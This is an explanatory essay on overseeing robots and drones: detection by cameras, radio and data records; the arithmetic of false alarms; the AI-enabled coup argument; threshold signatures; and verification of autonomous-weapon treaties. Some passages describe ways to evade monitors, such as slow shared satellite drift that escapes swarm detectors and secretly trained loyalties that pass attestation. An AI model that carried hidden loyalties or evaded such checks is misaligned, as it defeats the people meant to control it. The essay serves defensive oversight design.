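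Aftabi and colleagues' software estimated the arm's joint angles from video and compared them with the angles that the arm reported. In the tests, the arm's gripper ended up between 0.2 and 5 centimetres too low while the arm reported angles recorded during a normal cycle. The camera system raised alarms earlier and more often than three alternative versions, and the improvement was clearest for the smallest deviations. The researchers set the false-alarm rate at 0.5% of video frames, which at 30 frames a second means about nine false alarms a minute, so a factory would have to wait for a cluster of alarms before stopping the arm.

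A fixed camera suits an arm that is bolted to the floor, but robots that travel need other forms of outside monitoring. One option for drones is Remote ID, a signal that most civilian drones in the United States must broadcast to report their identity and position. The drone supplies this information itself, and Sharifi and colleagues call the system "highly unsecured", so much of the signal's value comes from comparing it with radar or camera data.

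| Radar or camera | Remote ID | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Drone seen | Same position | Normal flight, or a captured drone that still broadcasts correctly |
| Drone seen | No signal | Exempt drone, broken transmitter or deliberate concealment |
| Drone seen | Different position | False broadcast, or false satellite positioning |
| Nothing seen | Position broadcast | Invented drone, or one that the radar missed |

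If someone slowly shifts a drone's satellite position, the drone will broadcast the false position as its real one. Radar can detect the shift, however slowly it grew, once it exceeds the radar's own error. But radar has trouble with small drones because they fly low behind buildings and can look like birds.

A weaker check may need only one radio receiver. *PLA for Drone RID Frames via Motion Estimation and Consistency Verification* (2026) is about testing whether Remote ID messages fit the drone's estimated motion. A sender on a rooftop who claims to be flying at 15 metres per second should fail this test. Gusts and vibration make a real drone's motion irregular, which makes the comparison harder.

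Radio transmissions can also expose a robot that under-reports what it sends. In an extra test, Kekatos and colleagues had their robots report a total of 800 bytes, below the group's limit of 900. An independent radio receiver counted the actual total of 1,200 bytes, and the monitor identified the robots that had under-reported.

For a delivery robot, the mobile network's data records could provide a check on the robot's own log. Suppose the log accounts for 200 megabytes in a day, but the network recorded 1,100. The missing 900 megabytes would be enough for an hour of video at 2 megabits a second. The depot's charger offers another check. If a robot normally uses 40 watt-hours per kilometre, a secret detour of 3 kilometres adds 120 watt-hours to its next charge. Cold weather or a heavy load could also increase the charge, so an unusually large one is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove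 a takeover.

Operators can also compare robots with one another. A robot that stops outside houses four times as often as others in the same district is worth investigating. But comparison fails when something affects the whole fleet equally. If false satellite signals move five drones' reported positions 10 metres east, the distances between those positions stay the same. Park and Yoo tested a published detector that relies on such distances. It flagged a shared drift only 1.7% of the time, which is less than the 5% of normal cases its designers' threshold allowed it to flag by mistake.

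The remedy is a reference outside the group, such as a fixed radio beacon or a landmark that a drone's camera can recognise. In one set of simulations, satellite positions drifted by about 10.1 metres, and trusted references on some of the drones let the researchers locate the others to within a median of 0.39 metres. The references can drift as well. When an attack began a quarter of the way through the mission, Park and Yoo found that the slowest drift they could detect was roughly

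v = 2.66γ + 1.3

with both v and the reference's own drift γ in centimetres per second. A reference that might drift by 1 centimetre a second could therefore hide an attack of up to about 4.

An operator that compares its delivery robots only with each other could miss a hostile update that changes all of them overnight. Last month's records from the same streets would give it a baseline from before the update.

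### 144 false alarms a day

Suppose a monitor checks each of the 10,000 robots in the imaginary fleet once a minute, and one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm. That rate is far lower than the 5% in the survey of four-legged robots.

10,000 robots × 1,440 minutes = 14.4 million checks a day

14.4 million / 100,000 = 144 false alarms a day

If someone captures one robot every 30 days and the monitor always detects it, staff will receive one real alarm and about 4,320 false ones in that time. Any given alarm has a 1 in 4,321 chance of being real, or about 0.02%. A false-alarm rate of 5% would produce 720,000 false alarms a day.

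Checking 144 alarms at ten minutes each takes 24 hours of work, or three people on eight-hour shifts, which a company with 10,000 robots could afford. Keeping those people alert through thousands of false alarms is harder, because human vigilance fades quickly.

The operator could require two alarms in a row from the same robot. False alarms usually aren't independent, because a loose wheel that triggers one at 14:00 will probably still be loose at 14:01. If they were independent, two in a row would happen only about once every two years, but if one in ten persists to the next check, the staff still get about 14 a day. That is still a big improvement. It delays detection by one minute, which matters little if the captor is filming houses but a lot if he is driving the robot at a crowd.

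Combining different kinds of evidence helps more, because a loose wheel doesn't increase a robot's mobile data. If the network's data count wrongly flags one robot in 100 each day, only one or two of the 144 false alarms will coincide with a flag from the data count. But requiring both checks to flag a robot means missing more captures. If each check independently detects 80% of captures, both will detect only 64%, and a captor who stores his video on the robot might evade the data count.

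An operator shouldn't respond to every alarm in the same way. A weak alarm can trigger another automatic check, such as a fresh attestation or a comparison with the day's orders. Stopping a robot in the street should require stronger evidence, unless the suspected behaviour could injure someone within seconds.

### When the commands are valid

Misuse by an authorised owner is harder to detect than capture, because only the purpose of the command is wrong. If an owner tells his drone to follow his former partner, it flies as the model predicts. He would send the same command to film his daughter's bicycle race, but his daughter has agreed to be followed.

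A delivery company can compare an employee's command with the day's orders, but a monitor has nothing to compare a private owner's command with, because private owners don't have to file a reason for each flight.

In the swarm study, Kekatos and colleagues also ran seven legitimate missions that resembled forbidden ones, and their monitor correctly raised no alarm. In one of them, the robots collected the complete profile of the site with the commander's authorisation. The rule has to allow this, or the robots couldn't do lawful work. But the monitor would also raise no alarm if a commander authorised the collection for a corrupt purpose.

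An overseer could look for suspicious patterns, such as a drone that visits the same stranger's street on five different days. Suppose 10 of 10,000 owners are stalking someone, and this rule catches 8 of them. If 5% of the other owners also fit the pattern, perhaps because they film building work or visit relatives, the rule flags about 500 innocent people. Someone would also have to record where every owner flies, which many people would reasonably object to.

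If the operator suspects that a robot has been captured, it can often check by asking the owner whether he sent the command. His answer is weak evidence when the operator suspects misuse, because he is the suspect. The person under a drone can best tell whether its owner is a stalker or a father at a bicycle race.

Remote ID could help that person. A phone app that receives the signal could warn her that the same drone has been near her in three different places, as phones already warn people about unknown tracking tags. The owner could prevent this warning by disabling the transmitter, and pavement robots broadcast no equivalent signal.

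## Verification when the owner or the overseer is the suspect

A drone company that suspects an owner of stalking can look at evidence the owner doesn't control. Such evidence is much harder to get when the suspect runs the monitor, stores the logs and decides which software is approved.

Suppose a minister orders 5,000 armed police robots to surround parliament on the night before it votes on removing him. The robots run the approved software, so attestation succeeds. The order has a valid signature, the logs record it accurately on servers that his staff run, and the behavioural monitor detects no deviation from the order. Every safeguard has done what engineers designed it to do, which is to protect the minister's control of the robots from other people.

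While he holds office, this is misuse. If parliament manages to vote him out, any order he gives after that is capture, even though nothing inside the robots has changed.

### The coup argument

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. The report covers AI in general, but its argument about robotic forces rests on four premises.

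1. Anyone who seizes power by force needs many people to carry out the orders, and those people can refuse.
2. Machines could eventually replace most of those people.
3. The machines might obey one person or a small group, even if the orders were illegal.
4. Military competition could push governments to deploy such machines before adequate safeguards exist.

If all four hold, a leader could carry out a coup that his own soldiers would have stopped.

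History supports the first premise, although refusing orders doesn't always work, and the argument requires only that it sometimes does. In August 1991 the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. But when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, the army court-martialled him and the troops went in without him.

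Nobody knows whether or when the second premise will come true. Armed robots still need people to load, charge and repair them, and those people can refuse too, but there would be fewer people to refuse. If one technician could look after 50 robots, the minister would need 100 technicians instead of 5,000 police officers, and it is much easier to choose 100 people for their loyalty than 5,000.

Davidson and his co-authors describe two ways military robots could become loyal to a head of state. He could openly insist that they put his commands first, or someone at the maker could secretly train them to be loyal to him. A secret loyalty would be a kind of hidden trigger, so the robots could pass their tests and every later attestation.

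Recent American plans are relevant to the fourth premise. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that on 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Defense Department, ordered preparations for a single autonomous warfare command by October 2027. The next day the Army issued guidance to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and other systems by fiscal year 2028. The president can create the command himself, but he must notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate must confirm its four-star commander. These plans reduce the number of people whose agreement a plotter would need, though they don't suggest a plot, and armed forces have good reasons to put one officer in charge.

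Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups" recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for secret loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers limits how many robots a hidden loyalty can affect. But according to the paper, coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. If four suppliers each provided a quarter of the minister's 5,000 robots, one disloyal supplier would still control 1,250, and the other 3,750 would help only if someone could lawfully order them to resist.

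Robots that obey the law instead of their commander would sometimes have to decide what the law is. In 1993 President Boris Yeltsin dissolved the Russian parliament, the constitutional court ruled against him, and parliament voted to remove him. Each side claimed to be acting lawfully. Tanks then shelled the parliament building, which the Alpha unit had refused to storm two years earlier. An army may also reasonably fear that an enemy could trick its robots into refusing a lawful order, much as the planted note misled the planners in the swarm simulation.

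Some people who worry more about AI systems seizing power for themselves object that the leader might not stay in charge. He would have to trust the machines with the whole operation and would have few people left to keep them in check. That seems right, but this risk gives everyone else another reason to prevent the coup.

A supplier can act as a check by refusing certain uses. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions". A government can fairly object to a private company having a veto over its weapons, especially since a supplier that can build in limits could also build in loyalty to a particular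 person or group. Shared control is meant to avoid relying on the government or the supplier alone.

### Two-person authorisation

The simplest form of shared control requires two people to approve a dangerous order. One officer writes and signs the order. A second officer reads it on a separate device, checks it against something independent, such as a warrant, and signs it with a different key. The root of trust in each robot checks both signatures and rejects the order if either is missing.

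Each robot has to check the two signatures itself. If a central server checks them and then sends the robots a single approved command, whoever controls the server can skip the check.

American nuclear missile crews follow a two-person rule. Two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule protects against a rogue officer but not against the president, who has sole authority to order a nuclear attack, because the second officer confirms only that the order is genuine.

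The minister's police force has the same problem if both officers work for him, because he can order them to sign or replace them with people who will. The second signature protects parliament only if the second signer answers to someone other than the minister.

### A 3-of-5 signature

An update for the whole fleet should have stricter protection than a single order. A threshold signature splits the private signing key into shares, so that a set number of holders can sign together but any smaller number can't. For the police robots, the maker, the police force, a parliamentary committee, a court and an independent laboratory might each hold a share, and any three of them could approve an update.

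The method relies on a fact about curves. Two points fix a straight line, but it takes three to fix a parabola. A dealer can therefore hide the key as the height of a parabola at x = 0 and give each holder one other point on it. In a toy version, the dealer uses

f(x) = 42 + 10x + 5x²

and keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by 97. The key is f(0), or 42.

Suppose the hash of the update is 8. Someone with the whole key would compute 42 × 8 = 336 and take the remainder, 45, as the signature. The holders can produce the same signature without putting the key together. Each multiplies their own share by 8 to get a partial signature.

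| Holder | x | Share of the key | Partial signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | 1 | 57 | 68 |
| Police force | 2 | 82 | 74 |
| Parliamentary committee | 3 | 20 | 63 |
| Court | 4 | 65 | 35 |
| Laboratory | 5 | 23 | 87 |

If the maker, the committee and the court approve the update, anyone can combine their partial signatures:

2 × 68 − 2 × 63 + 35 = 45

The multipliers 2, −2 and 1 depend only on which three holders take part. If the committee, the court and the laboratory approve it instead, the sum is

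10 × 63 − 15 × 35 + 6 × 87 = 627

and the remainder is again 45. Two holders can't do this. For every possible key from 0 to 96, exactly one such curve passes through their two points, so their shares tell them nothing about which key is right.

The toy version isn't secure, because anyone who knows the hash and the signature can work back to 42. Real schemes use much larger numbers and operations that nobody knows how to reverse, and the robots check the result like any other signature. These schemes can also work without a dealer, so that nobody knows the whole key. Each holder draws a secret curve and sends every other holder one point on it. Each holder then adds up the points it has received, which gives it a share of a key that none of them has seen.

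The holders also have to check what they sign. Ideally, several of them would build the software from its source code and confirm that their hash matches the maker's. If they all sign whatever hash the maker sends, having five holders gives no more protection than having one.

### Collusion and emergencies

Any three holders who collude can sign a hostile update, and the robots will accept it like any other. If each holder independently had a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three of the five were corrupt would be about 0.12%. This advantage over a single holder disappears if the minister appoints three of them.

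Three holders can also block an update by refusing to sign it, which is dangerous if the update fixes a serious flaw. Requiring four signatures would make a hostile update harder to approve, but it would also let any two holders block a good one.

Waiting for key holders, such as a judge, is a bigger problem in an emergency, for example when a fault starts sending robots into traffic at 3 a.m. The holders could agree in advance that two of them may stop the fleet or return it to the last version that three of them approved. That version may contain an old security flaw, but at least three holders have examined it.

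A fast route for new software is much riskier. The minister could invent an emergency, and a coup may need only one night, so an emergency update could do its damage even if the holders made it expire after 24 hours unless a third person signed it. Any emergency rule for armed robots should therefore let fewer people than usual restrict what the robots do, but never let fewer people expand it.

Threshold signing is also too slow for approving each shot in a battle. A court can instead help approve the software and standing limits, such as where the robots may operate and whether they may use lethal force.

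### Separate custody

Even if five holders control updates, the minister can still give orders, and if his staff keep the only logs, he can alter them afterwards. Separate custody means giving these powers to different bodies. The police would command the robots, and the five holders would approve updates. A court could receive the latest hash of each robot's log every ten minutes, to expose any later changes. A laboratory that answers to parliament could run the attestation verifier with its own list of approved software.

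On the night before the vote, the court would have evidence that the robots' logs had grown, but its hashes wouldn't show what the orders said, and it couldn't stop the robots. Parliament would need a power that works immediately. For example, the robots could be designed to stop at the edge of the streets around the building unless they had a fresh permit signed by parliament's own head of security.

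The maker of the chip that checks the permit could still be dishonest and build in a way around the check. Buying the chips from a different company than the one that writes the driving software would help, because a hidden loyalty in only the chip or only the software wouldn't be enough to misuse the robot.

Since 8 September 2026, Pentagon guidance has required a person to approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. These records would help an outside auditor, but the people who keep them and approve the changes all work on the Pentagon's behalf.

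### A switch that an inspector can't see

States that distrust each other have no shared parliament or court to oversee their robots. Suppose one country promises that its armed drones attack only targets that a person has selected, and a rival sends inspectors to check. The inspectors can count the drones and look at the control desks. But a remotely controlled drone may already be able to find, track and rank targets by itself, and an instruction to wait for approval may be all that stops it from attacking them.

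Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wrote that converting a weapon to full autonomy could be as simple as flipping a software switch. They considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option, and thought states would find an attempt to verify this far too intrusive. The inspected state could also install different software as soon as the inspectors left.

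Repeated attestation could detect such a change, but a state is unlikely to let a rival query its drones in flight, since the responses could reveal their positions. Inspectors who read the software closely enough to understand it may also learn how to defeat it.

Gubrud and Altmann point out that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to verify, because most such vehicles have nowhere for a crew to sit. Such a ban would now require many states to give up weapons they already have. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) estimates that around 40 states have armed uncrewed aircraft.

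Studying an attack afterwards may not show whether a person chose the target. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small attack drone, and said the drone could strike without a data link to its operator. The panel didn't establish whether any Kargu-2 had selected a target by itself. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information still doesn't always show how far people were involved in individual attacks.

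### Sealed engagement records

Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed verifying each attack instead of the weapon's software. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an expert group that campaigns for limits on robotic weapons.

1. An operator and a commander, who may be the same person, are each responsible for a physical key containing an identity code. The weapon won't work without these keys.
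2. The control desk records what the operator sees, the commands the desk receives, and video of the operator's hands on the controls.
3. When the operator orders an attack, a device at the desk computes a hash of the recording from just before the target was chosen up to the order, and adds the time. The authors call the device a "glass box" because its design would be public.
4. A second glass box on the weapon detects the shot and records its time, along with a hash of the weapon's own data. The box at the desk sends over its hash and time as well, which links that weapon to that desk.
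5. An international treaty organisation registers the weapons, inspects the boxes periodically and collects the hashes. The state keeps the recordings.
6. If there is enough evidence to suspect an illegal autonomous attack, the organisation can ask the state for the recording and compare it with the hash.

If the desk recorded an order at 14:03:09 and the drone fired at 14:03:12, the order could have caused the shot. If the desk's first order came at 14:03:15, either the drone fired before anyone told it to or one of the clocks was wrong.

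Because the organisation already holds the hash, the state can't answer a complaint by filming an innocent operator afterwards. It also doesn't have to reveal anything about its thousands of other attacks. A thief who stole the organisation's whole database couldn't decipher the hashes but could read the times stored with them, which is more than the "strings of gibberish" that Gubrud and Altmann claim the thief would get. A rival who found 400 entries for one night would learn how many attacks the state had ordered, and when.

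The times could also help the overseer. If one desk ordered 60 attacks in a minute, its operator had an average of one second to consider each target. The organisation could notice this without opening any recordings.

### Gaps in the records

A recording can show what was on the operator's screen but not whether he thought about it, so a person who presses "yes" whenever the software suggests a target would still produce a valid record. Gubrud and Altmann try to prevent this by requiring the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. This is a demanding standard for any army that already uses software to find targets.

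The scheme also works best for weapons that return. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own glass box, so the organisation loses the time of the shot unless the drone transmitted it first. A drone whose radio link is jammed can't receive an order to attack. Armies want autonomous weapons partly for that situation, so that is when they would be most tempted to break the rule.

A state could also build unregistered weapons without glass boxes, or claim that an enemy shell had destroyed the recording. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, rely on routine inspections and national intelligence to reveal secret programmes large enough to be a serious threat. They called their design a "conceptual sketch". Altmann was still arguing for it in 2024, but no treaty exists that would put it into practice.

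Random checks would strengthen the scheme. If the organisation opened 5% of records at random and 100 of a state's recorded attacks had broken the rules, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. But states would have to reveal more about lawful attacks, and the checks would still miss unregistered weapons.

Later work on arms control for military AI has considered limits on a weapon's physical features, which inspectors can measure. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second on a 20-minute battery can't travel more than about 18 kilometres, whatever software somebody installs after the inspection. That range limits where an unauthorised attack could happen, but it doesn't show who selects the drone's targets. The state could still fit a bigger battery, though that takes longer than changing a setting and leaves parts for an inspector to find.

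### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the original 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban weapons that select their own targets.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) treats "appropriate" as a flexible term. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new version kept the old one's ambiguity. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the wording to mean that, in practice, people must be able to understand, intervene in and override the system. A drone that attacks after losing its radio link would presumably fail that test but might pass a looser one. An inspector can't verify compliance until the two sides agree on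 which test applies.

The directive is more specific about procedure. The department must test weapons under realistic conditions and design them to reduce the risk that they attack unintentionally or that unauthorised people take control of them. Senior officials must approve most weapons that select their own targets, both before development and again before use. Some supervised defences against incoming attacks are exempt from that review. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits.

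In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by late November, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force.

Other Pentagon documents point towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine from April 2026 that refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move people from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Both could be accurate, since the official was describing current practice. But the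 department hasn't published the doctrine, and outsiders have no records to check the reply against.

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible AI principles, though most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow them. Some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, but three in ten is a poor result on such a basic question as monitoring.

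The directive leaves approval with officials of the same department that wants the weapons. A Senate defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it. Congress would be better informed under the bill, but it would still depend on what the Pentagon chose to record.

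### The November 2026 conference

International talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva, a group of government experts had settled on elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, but had not decided whether it should be legally binding. At the conference, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on firm rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

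The conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a weaker result. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that in October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had supported a call for negotiations.

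According to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention hosting the talks works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Some observers want to move the talks elsewhere, which would allow a stronger treaty, but the states that make many of the weapons probably wouldn't join it.

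News accounts of the outcome mention no agreed way to verify compliance. The experts must decide what to prohibit before anyone can design a verification method. A ban on weapons that target people is easier to check than a duty to keep "meaningful" control.

### Whether partial verification is worth having

Russia and the United States have long maintained that existing international humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, which would make a new treaty and a system to verify it unnecessary. Gubrud and Altmann themselves mention that states regularly respect the bans on blinding lasers and expanding "dumdum" bullets, although neither ban has compliance measures. But armies expect autonomous weapons to be far more useful than blinding lasers, so they have more to lose from a ban.

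Sceptics have a better argument, which is that a rival may be able to cheat in minutes by changing software. A state that keeps its promise could then be at a serious disadvantage in a war, and a weak inspection scheme might make it complacent.

Gubrud and Altmann answer that verification only has to make cheating unattractive. They expect that if records, inspections and intelligence are used together, no state would find "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits" worth the risk of exposure. This is too optimistic about a state that is losing a war, because the benefits to that state would be neither uncertain nor hypothetical. Their argument is more convincing in peacetime, because a state would need to test autonomous weapons extensively before relying on them, and large tests are hard to hide.

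A state could also use the records to refute a false accusation, by opening the sealed recording to show that its operator chose the target. It could start depositing its hashes with a neutral country now, without a treaty or Russia's consent, but its rivals would believe the recordings only if they could inspect the glass boxes.
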